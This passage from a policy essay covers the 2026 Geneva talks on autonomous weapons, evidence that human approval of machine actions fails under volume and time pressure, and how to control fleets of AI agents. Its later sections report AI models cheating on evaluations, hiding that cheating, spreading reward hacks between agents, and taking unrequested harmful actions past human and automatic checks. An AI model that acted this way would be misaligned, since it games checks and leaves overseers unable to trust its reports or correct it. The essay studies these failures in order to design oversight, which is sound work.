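| "appropriate levels of human judgment" | US directive | Yes, after senior review and an informed decision to launch |
| "meaningful human control" over individual attacks | Article 36, 2013 | Perhaps, if the search is small and short enough to count as one attack |
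| Bans on unpredictable and anti-personnel systems, limits on others | ICRC, 2021 | Over empty sea under supervision, but not over farms |
| "appropriate care" | Political declaration, 2023 | Yes |
| "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Expert group's drafts | Probably, if the commander could anticipate and limit its effects |

All five rows might give the same answer for a ten-minute search over open water, but their answers diverge as the area grows, the search gets longer or civilians come within range. The directive lets the commander choose the limits, subject to the weapon's approval and the law of war, while the ICRC wants a treaty to set some of them for everybody.

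#### Can a commander verify a target that nobody has chosen yet?

This disagreement stems from a legal dispute. Sari (2026), an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, divides the duty to verify targets into four steps: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and singling out the actual person or object. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* explains that people can complete all four before launch when an operator selects the target in advance. The munition's commander can't complete the last step before launch, because nobody yet knows which radar will transmit.

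Sari concludes that no one can fully discharge the duty to verify at the moment of activation. If that is right, the commander's judgment at launch, on which the directive relies heavily, is not enough. Either the munition's sensor or a person watching a screen has to finish the verification during the search. This alone does not mean that a person must approve each strike, since the law requires only what is feasible.

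A related dispute concerns the ban on indiscriminate attacks, which requires attackers to direct a weapon at a "specific military objective". SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that some people think a class of targets can be specific enough, while others disagree. If a class is enough, "any radar of these two models inside this square" could qualify. If it isn't, nearly every weapon that searches for its targets would be hard to justify under the rule.

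#### Weapons that target people

Limits on how long and where a weapon can operate do little to settle the dispute over autonomous weapons that target people. In August 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line", according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026). The directive does not prohibit such targeting, so Guterres and Spoljaric could still object to a weapon that had passed senior review, even if it searched only one street for five minutes.

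### September 2026: the cuts to the text

The expert group's last session under its mandate ran from 31 August to 4 September. The draft under discussion, which the chair had circulated in July, required human judgement and control and listed specific measures for exercising them. It also required the operation of autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In a working paper for the session, ICRC (2026) said the draft's ban on weapons with uncontrollable effects and its predictability requirement together reflected the existing law against indiscriminate attacks. The predictability requirement had been removed from the December draft, and Human Rights Watch had asked for it to be restored.

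On Thursday 3 September the chair circulated a shorter version. He had removed a paragraph on making and acquiring weapons that could not be used lawfully. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but that "should" might weaken states' existing duties. An automatic transcript, the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the reactions. Switzerland called the text the "minimum substantive basis" for moving forward, and Belgium warned against eroding it further. The American delegate was largely positive and called the remaining work of stating the law correctly "really a technical exercise".

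Much more came out before the group adopted its report late on Friday. The Washington Post later described the final negotiations, citing three people familiar with them and documents it had seen, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). A longer summary in Ukrainian, InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), says American and Russian representatives made numerous changes over about 15 hours. The cuts included:

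- the requirement that systems work predictably and reliably
- a provision on taking ethical considerations into account
- a requirement that a person review military targets identified by AI before a strike

The session was closed to cameras and civil-society observers. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the edits. One of the Post's sources called it "death by a thousand paper cuts".

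The Post's sources were anonymous, but Austria supported part of their account on the record. At a preparatory meeting the following week, the Austrian delegate said that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. The chair told the same meeting that the agreed text was "a monumental result". Both statements come from another automatic transcript, the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

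#### What the deletions changed

The first deletion seems odd, because the directive requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as expected and be robust. The American remarks on 3 September suggest an explanation. The United States wanted the text to distinguish clearly between existing law and everything else, and the chair had acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms in the predictability paragraph as agreed legal concepts. The United States could require reliable weapons under its own policy and still refuse to make reliability an international standard. But it could also rewrite that policy, and the Pentagon was under orders to do so.

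According to the chair, the adopted text still requires that people can understand an autonomous weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. That preserves some of the idea of predictability but less of reliability, because a commander might understand that a munition attacks the wrong kind of radar one time in ten.

The effect of losing the human review clause depends on how broadly it would have applied. If it covered every target an AI system found, even after launch, it would have required per-action approval and ruled out some weapons that the directive allows. If it covered only lists that software prepares for planners, it would have applied to the program with 200 suspected targets, which the American senior review does not cover.

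The central phrase also changed. Türkiye's closing statement, in another UN transcript, refers to the phrase "control and human judgment" as appearing throughout the text. With the words in that order, it is no longer clear that "human" applies to "control". Türkiye also said for the record that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control. The directive's supporters could accept that reading, since the directive doesn't require constant control either.

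### Which weapons the text covers

The report's working definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system partly resembles the directive's, since both depend on whether a weapon can select and engage targets without a person intervening. The chair also recorded that a "specific group of targets" meant a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack had identified themselves, such as a particular formation, and not a class of targets from which the machine chooses. The directive makes almost the same distinction for semi-autonomous weapons.

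The directive classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous by what its owners intend it to do, while the Geneva definition depends only on what a system can do. A drone that could pick its own targets might therefore count as autonomous in Geneva even if its owners always had an operator choose the targets.

The Geneva definition is also narrower because it covers only systems capable of causing loss of life, while the directive covers non-lethal weapons too. According to SIPRI, China, Israel, Russia and the United States had insisted on keeping the word "lethal", which was in the group's mandate.

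The definition may also cover some targeting software. Earlier drafts required a weapon and its technological components to be functionally integrated, but the new wording only describes them as "operating together". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari argues that this looser wording could cover a changing network in which one sensor finds a target, a separate program checks it and a third machine fires. Parts of that network might then need legal review even though they aren't weapons. The chair said the new wording meant the same as the old, so this could become a dispute in later talks.

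### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Support for a treaty had been growing. In September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) put the number at over 70 by August 2026. Midway through the conference, the campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but that figure isn't directly comparable because, according to the legal news site Jurist, it includes states that were merely open to negotiating a binding instrument.

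Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Early in the week, a clear majority of states supported a proposal to negotiate one by 2028, and a dozen backed a one-year deadline. Little of the proposal survived, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia held up the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening, all the important words were in square brackets, which mark text that delegations haven't agreed on.

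Supporters then made one concession after another. The protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

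The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Because consensus is required, the United States and Russia can each block a binding result at the end as well.

#### Why Russia and the United States objected

At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia said that existing law already applied fully to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing case for preventive bans or restrictions. It also expected autonomous weapons to bring advantages in complying with the law of war. It accepted that human control mattered, but wanted each state to decide on the "specific forms and methods" of control. In November its delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

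The United States also held that existing law was enough, and at the conference it preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. In its 2018 paper, it had warned that technology could soon make new international standards obsolete. That worry is reasonable for a treaty full of technical specifications, but less persuasive against a ban on targeting people or a duty to limit time and area, because neither depends on a particular kind of software.

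Lawyers disagree about what existing law requires when a machine picks the target, which also weakens the claim that existing law is enough. Austria warned in September that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. If each state chooses its own forms of control, one army may treat a month-long search as a single lawful attack while another treats it as a crime.

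#### The reaction

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, called the mandate a "significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The expert group must now draft an instrument, whereas previously it only had to formulate elements of one.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called the outcome "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, said that delay put civilians at risk because armies were already using the technology. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. During the conference it had urged states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force", which combines the critics' standard of "meaningful human control" with the directive's phrase "over the use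 of force".

Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. Governments did this for the 1997 treaty against antipersonnel mines, after the CCW had failed to agree on a ban. Neither the United States nor Russia joined that treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could ban those that target people, but it would not bind the United States without its consent, and the Pentagon could go on approving such weapons under its own directive.

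## What happens when people must approve every action: evidence from weapons and software agents

One provision deleted from the Geneva text in September 2026 would have required a person to review AI-identified targets before a strike. Supporters of such rules expect the reviewer to notice when the machine is wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had approved the shot, but one accident can't show how often approval fails. Experiments and records of software use give a better idea, and they mostly suggest that approvals are unreliable when people must give them quickly and often.

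### Choosing a missile on paper

In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that an operator could redirect in flight. One strike might involve 128 missiles, some circling until a target appeared. Mary Cummings, an engineer at MIT, and her colleague Stephanie Guerlain wanted to know whether the computer should recommend which missile to redirect.

*The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, describes an experiment in which 64 engineering students received training and a printed table of missiles, targets and deadlines. Each student chose a missile for a new target twice, once from the table alone and once with symbols showing how the computer ranked the three candidates. For half the students, the briefing included intelligence that the computer's formula could not take into account, which made its top recommendation wrong.

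The students decided significantly faster with the recommendations but were not significantly more accurate overall. They made significantly more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024, so a gap this large would be unlikely if the quality of the advice made no difference). They had the information they needed to reject the bad advice, and it was the kind that is supposed to justify having a person there, like the news that an air raid has been cancelled.

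Cummings and Guerlain took the recommendations out of their design. The computer would still find every missile that could reach the target, but the operator would choose among them without a ranking. They also cite an experiment in which good advice helped pilots deal with ice in flight, but pilots who received bad advice did worse than those who received none.

The participants were students working on paper, and each made only one choice with the computer's help. The experiment shows that a recommendation can mislead people who have reason to doubt it, but not how often a trained naval operator would make the same mistake.

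Time pressure might make this worse. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues tested whether people planning missile strikes rely more on automation when they are short of time. The participants used the automation more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly, so the increased use doesn't necessarily mean they were thinking less.

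### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In a much larger survey experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 ordinary adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, reacted to military advice. The final version appeared in 2024.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. They did five practice rounds, then ten more in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In some rounds they got no advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had finished its testing and training.

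People changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to people with a little knowledge trusting AI without knowing its limits. Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, and those who got none right did so over 25% of the time.

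Changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, though, since the advice was right about half the time. The results at the top of the scale may also depend on few people, as only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. In just the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

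Military training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't prove it, because West Point selects its students and the cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the public did.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. Such rejections can be deadly. By their account, when the US Navy shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew didn't believe it.

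The 45% figure is probably too high, however. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four-ninths of those rounds, would produce only about 524 trials with advice, including those where the AI agreed. The results cover 516. The "rejections" therefore seem to include cases in which a cadet answered correctly, the AI agreed, and the cadet kept the answer.

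Both experiments differ from real approval in two ways that may make people look more careful than they would be at work. Participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an approver usually sees the machine's proposal first. The advice was also wrong about half the time, so they had good reason to doubt it. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. On the other hand, real approvers may have more than ten seconds, and they know that lives depend on the answer.

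### Twenty seconds for each target

In April 2024 two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported on how the Israeli military had chosen people to attack in Gaza. Six unnamed intelligence officers told them about an AI system called Lavender. According to the summary of their account in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* (Meyer, 2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100 based on how closely they resembled known militants. At one point, its list of potential targets reportedly included as many as 37,000 people. The officers said they knew Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time.

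One officer quoted in The Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* spent 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. The officer claimed to have "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to an extract from the original report in Longreads (2024), officers normally checked only that the target was male. This might catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked as a militant.

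Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or less than three working days for ten officers. At half an hour each, the same officers would need 231 working days. These sums are only an illustration, because the reports don't establish that officers reviewed everyone on the list. But they help explain why another Israeli source, quoted by The Conversation, said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

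The Israeli military disputed much of this. In a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said it used no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that every strike required a separate assessment of expected civilian harm.

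The statement mostly describes the rules, while the officers described what they did, so parts of both accounts could be true. Officers could have been required to examine each target and have done so in 20 seconds. The accounts conflict more directly over whether Lavender picked out people as suspected militants.

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they attribute how the military used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

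Even if the officers' account is accurate, it doesn't show that automation bias caused the short reviews. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests a mixture of automation bias, pressure to produce targets, and fatigue. The commanders' choices may have mattered more. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* reports that commanders had loosened the criteria for attacking people at home and raised the number of civilian deaths they would accept. Training reviewers to distrust a machine would do little about such orders. To separate the causes, an investigator would need to know how long each review took, what the officer looked at, and how often officers rejected a target.

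### How many machines one person can handle

Researchers who study people supervising several robots or drones use a simple formula for "fan-out", the number of machines one operator can manage:

machines per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. Suppose a drone needs 30 seconds of attention and can then fly safely on its own for 270 seconds. In that time the operator can attend to nine other drones (270 / 30 = 9), so one operator can handle ten in total.

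This is closer to an upper limit than a safe workload. The formula assumes that the drones are identical, that no two need help at once, and that the operator takes no breaks and doesn't slow down. It also leaves out the time needed to remember what each drone was doing, unless someone includes that in the interaction time. If the operator takes 15 seconds to catch up before each 30-second interaction, the limit falls from ten drones to seven. A fuller version of the formula adds the time drones spend waiting for attention to the interaction time, which lowers the limit further.

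The formula can also make careless supervision look efficient. By its count, an operator who glances at each drone for six seconds can manage many more than one who takes 30, but it doesn't account for whether six seconds is long enough to spot a problem. To use the formula sensibly, someone first has to measure how long a good decision takes.

### What users of coding agents do

Weapons operators seldom leave public records of their approvals, but software companies can count how often users approve an agent's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked permission by default before running most commands or changing files.

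Many users stopped wanting to be asked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent do everything without approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

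Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder was more skeptical, concluding that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Most of the common reasons for interrupting also had little to do with danger. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). An interruption shows that somebody was paying attention, but not that they would have noticed a harmful command.

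When Claude Code asked for permission, users almost always gave it. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). By then, 62% of users had at some point turned off the prompts or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. To find out whether reviewers are reading the requests, someone has to include one they should refuse, without telling them.

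### One dangerous command

Anthropic ran sessions with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, but people who clicked through requests quickly may also have seen more of them. In that case, part of the drop would come from these faster testers making up a larger share of the group late in sessions.

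Anthropic also ran the commands past its automatic check, in which a second AI model examines the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. The check stopped 937 of the 1,053 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, about half a percentage point more.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose. People guarding their employer's database might read more carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make the automatic check the default, and its customers get more done when agents don't have to stop.

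Data from real use shows the same pattern but is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

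The automatic check did less well in Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, missing 17% of them. It often recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may mean only the copies on their own computer, not those shared with colleagues. A user who reviews actions carefully should have an advantage over the check because they know which they meant. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to the automatic check would arguably be a step backwards for somebody who was carefully checking every action.

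The programmer Simon Willison accepted that asking people to approve every action doesn't keep them safe, but he also pointed out that the automatic check had let 11% of the dangerous commands through. That failure rate may be tolerable when the worst result is losing an afternoon's work, but not when a command could empty someone's bank account.

### Fifty agents and 600 requests

Each of these testers supervised one agent. Suppose a company runs 50 agents and wants a person to approve every consequential action, such as a payment, a deletion or a message to a customer. If each agent takes 12 such actions an hour, reviewers receive 600 requests an hour. At 30 seconds per request, that is five hours of work every hour, so the company needs five people reviewing without pause.

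The fan-out formula gives the same answer of ten agents per reviewer. Each agent makes a request every five minutes, so, like each drone, it needs 30 seconds of attention and then none for four and a half minutes.

The result depends heavily on how long a review takes:

| Time per request | Reviewers working without pause | Reviewers working 45 minutes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 1 | 2 |
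| 20 seconds | 4 | 5 |
| 30 seconds | 5 | 7 |
| 3 minutes | 30 | 40 |

Even these numbers hold only if requests arrive at a steady rate. If several came at once, some agents would have to wait, and reviewers already busy every second would have no time to catch up.

The top row shows the most worrying case. A company that assigns one person to the whole fleet can still claim that a human approves every action, but that person has six seconds for each. Keeping up with that pace is enough to make the reviewer careless, even if nobody tells them to be.

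Using five reviewers might not be much safer. Each would see 120 requests an hour and reach the 50th after 25 minutes, the point beyond which Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, the fleet would produce about five dangerous requests in an eight-hour day. At that refusal rate, the reviewers would stop roughly one of them every four days. Professional reviewers who did nothing else might do better than the testers, or they might get bored sooner.

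None of these experiments measured what happens when one person approves requests from several agents at once. The nearest evidence is an anecdote in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* about an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions in parallel with the automatic check on. He looks in when needed instead of approving each action. But when the agent reviews code on his behalf and the work affects other teams, he goes back to checking each item himself.

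### When approval is worth the wait

The engineer's exception makes sense because approving each action works best when the actions are rare, slow and irreversible. Reviewers still have attention to spare when actions are rare, and a few minutes' delay does little harm when they are slow. When nobody can undo an action, a reviewer has to catch any mistake beforehand.

A large bank transfer to a new recipient fits this description, and so does deleting the only copy of a customer database. Attacking a bridge usually does too, because staff can check overnight whether a refugee convoy has started using it. Shooting down a ballistic missile doesn't, because the missile will arrive before the reviewer has finished.

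Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to make up only 0.8% of Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. An AI model judged each action separately, so it could have missed harm that built up over several harmless-looking steps. But even if one in 50 of the imaginary fleet's requests were irreversible, there would be only 12 an hour. One reviewer could spend three minutes on each and have 24 minutes left over.

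Requiring approval also means that an agent, like a weapon, does nothing while the reviewer is absent or distracted, an advantage that error rates don't measure. When an action is irreversible, failing to act is usually better than acting wrongly. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though human reviewers did so badly in its own experiment.

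### Keeping reviewers alert

Asking users to make fewer, larger decisions may help. Claude Code's users approved 97% of individual requests, but Anthropic found that they rejected 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks. A plan is easier to judge than an isolated command because users can compare it with what they wanted. The figures aren't a fair test of alertness, though. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and plans may be wrong more often than single commands.

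Reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the machine they are checking. According to Kahn and colleagues, research on automation bias favours designs that make people think critically about a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations can backfire when they are too simple or too demanding. For a proposed air strike, the screen could show a recent photograph of the building beside its database label. For a payment, it could show the original invoice and the supplier's usual account number alongside the agent's summary.

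Reviewers could also be required to give their own answer first. An analyst could classify a building before seeing the software's label, as the participants did with the aircraft. This takes longer and is impractical for 600 requests an hour, but it prevents the machine's answer from becoming the starting point for the reviewer's judgment. Cummings and Guerlain's final design was a milder version that presented the options without recommending one.

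Telling reviewers how thoroughly the machine has been tested may also help. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser, human or AI, had finished extensive testing and training, but in only 4.6% when it was still being tested. The young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Reviewers can adjust their trust in this way only if they get honest test results that apply to the job the machine is doing now.

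Even well-trained operators need well-designed interfaces. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from a case study of aviation that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends keeping designs consistent, especially in systems that will be upgraded. A pilot or programmer who is used to seeing a warning in one place may miss it after an update moves it.

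Finally, an organisation can keep testing its reviewers by planting dangerous requests among the real ones, as Anthropic did once in each session. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. The planted requests would give reviewers a reason to keep looking, and the organisation would learn how many they miss. If they miss 86%, the organisation has to give each reviewer fewer requests or stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

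## Applying the directive's approach to fleets of civilian AI agents

A company that can't count on people to check every action has to control its agents in some other way. Under the directive, people decide in advance what a system may do, test it within those limits and keep watching it afterwards. But the Department of Defense wrote these rules for weapons, and the directive doesn't recommend them to anyone outside the department.

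Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used the same two conditions to judge control over weapons and over self-driving cars. Those conditions state what control requires but don't give firms a procedure to follow, so applying the directive's procedure to civilian agents is an inference. The fleet in the following example is imaginary, as are its prices and limits.

### Fifty agents paying refunds

An online shop uses 50 agents to settle refund claims. Each agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and then pays the claim, refuses it or passes it to a person. Each agent settles 12 claims an hour, so the fleet settles 600. Payouts average $20 per claim, or $12,000 an hour for the fleet.

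A munition's operating limits are an area, a time and a list of targets. The shop's equivalents might be a maximum of $100 per refund, on orders from the past 90 days, paid only to the card the customer used. But 600 refunds of $100 in an hour would still cost the shop $60,000, so the fleet also needs a limit on its total. If a fault made every agent pay the maximum at that rate, a ceiling of $15,000 an hour would stop the refunds after 15 minutes.

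The payment system should enforce these limits, because agents don't reliably follow written ones. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and told them, in increasingly strict terms, not to cheat. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% with the strictest one, but four models cheated more after a warning. Hacking tasks reward unusual shortcuts, so we can't infer much about refunds from these rates. Still, an agent can break a written $100 limit by mistake. If its account can't send more than $100, it would first have to get around the payment system.

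A weapon that can't keep to its limits must stop or ask its operator. A refund agent should do the same when a claim exceeds $100 or the order record contradicts the customer. If 2% of claims lead to a question, people get 12 questions an hour, which one supervisor can answer with care. If a new model asked about 10%, the same supervisor would get 60 an hour and might start answering without reading carefully. The shop should also set claims to wait when nobody answers, since a customer loses very little by getting $20 tomorrow instead of today.

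Asking works only if the agent notices that something is wrong. Software can easily compare an amount with $100, but no simple rule identifies a dishonest customer.

The directive requires tests against an enemy who adapts, which for the shop means fraudsters. Testers should send the fleet forged receipts, photographs of somebody else's broken kettle, and messages containing hidden instructions to the agent. They should also try repeatedly, because an attack that rarely works can still succeed after many attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI safety firm, includes a November 2026 competition in which people attacked 26 models and succeeded in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts. A fraudster with that success rate who tried 50 times would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

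Lawyers would check the fleet against consumer, payment and privacy law before it started work, and again before any change to its job. They would need trial data as well as the written refund policy, because a rule that looks neutral might still lead agents to refuse refunds to some groups of customers more often.

Somebody then has to approve the fleet, a job the directive gives to three officials from different parts of the department. The shop could ask its heads of customer service, security and legal affairs for approval, and let any of them refuse. They should sign a document that records the exact model, the limits and the test results, so that after an incident the shop can find out who accepted which risk.

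The supervisors need training too, including practice at shutting the fleet down. They also need to know what the testers found. If agents often misread handwritten receipts in the trials, a supervisor who doesn't know this has no reason to look more closely at claims with handwritten receipts.

### What 3,000 clean trials can prove

Suppose the shop tests the fleet on 3,000 claims and finds no failures. How often might it still fail?

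If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A fleet with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing.

For 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is one failure in 1,000 claims. At 600 claims an hour, that allows 0.6 failures an hour, or nearly five in an eight-hour day. The fleet may fail much less often, or never, but the trials can't establish that. The table gives the bound for other numbers of trials and the time people would need to check the results at three minutes per claim.

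| Clean trials | Failures the result still allows | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 48 a day | 15 |
| 3,000 | 4.8 a day | 150 |
| 14,400 | 1 a day | 720 |
| 3.6 million | 1 in 250 working days | 180,000 |

The fleet can run the trials quickly, since it processes 3,000 claims in five hours. But checking whether each trial decision was right would take 180,000 hours, which nobody will spend, so the shop can't prove by testing alone that serious failures are very rare.

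It can limit what each failure costs, however. If an agent can wrongly pay at most $100 per failure, then 4.8 failures a day cost at most $480 in overpayments, and many shops would accept that. The same failure rate in a munition might be intolerable. But the $100 limit doesn't cap other kinds of harm, such as sending one customer's address to another.

#### Failures that nobody notices

The bound also holds only if the checkers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, and the 3,000 trials are consistent with up to 1.2 failures an hour.

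Agents can make failures harder to notice. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, the models failed to acknowledge that they were cheating, and fewer than half said the rule-breaking was wrong when a user challenged them. A refund agent might close a difficult complaint by falsely recording that the customer had agreed to drop it. A checker who read only the agent's summary would count this as a success, so checkers need the customer's messages and the payment records.

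#### Agents that copy each other

The trials may not be independent either. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, built on six leading models, to test whether cheating spreads. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, and 94% of those that saw a cheat the automated check had accepted cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

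Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated. The habit also carried over to new problems. When shown an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

Some of these experiments made cheating tempting. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would count, a third of them cheated in the first round without an example to copy. A refund fleet might cheat much less often. But if its agents share notes about past claims, a trick that gets one false entry past the shop's automated check could soon spread across the fleet.

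This weakens the statistical bound. Suppose the shop had run its 3,000 trials as 60 tests of the whole fleet, with one claim per agent in each. If a single cheat usually spread to all 50 agents, the shop would have only 60 independent trials, and the bound would be 3/60, or one bad run in 20. Testing agents one at a time wouldn't help, because it would miss the spread. The shop should test the fleet as it will operate, and remove rejected cheats from the shared notes instead of just labelling them.

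### Why a new model needs a new approval

The directive requires a weapon to be approved again when it changes substantially. For the refund fleet, a substantial change might be a new model, a new task such as closing accounts, a new country, business customers, or a new kind of fraud. The shop is most likely to overlook a change of model, because the agents' job and the supervisors' screens stay the same.

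Gray Swan's results from December 2026 suggest how much can change. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the measure of success without properly doing the job. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Gray Swan averages the share of runs in which the agent cheated.

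| Replacement | Old model's rate | New model's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with Gemini 4 Neon | 62.8% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.1% | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon with Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra with Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 0.8% | 18.6% |

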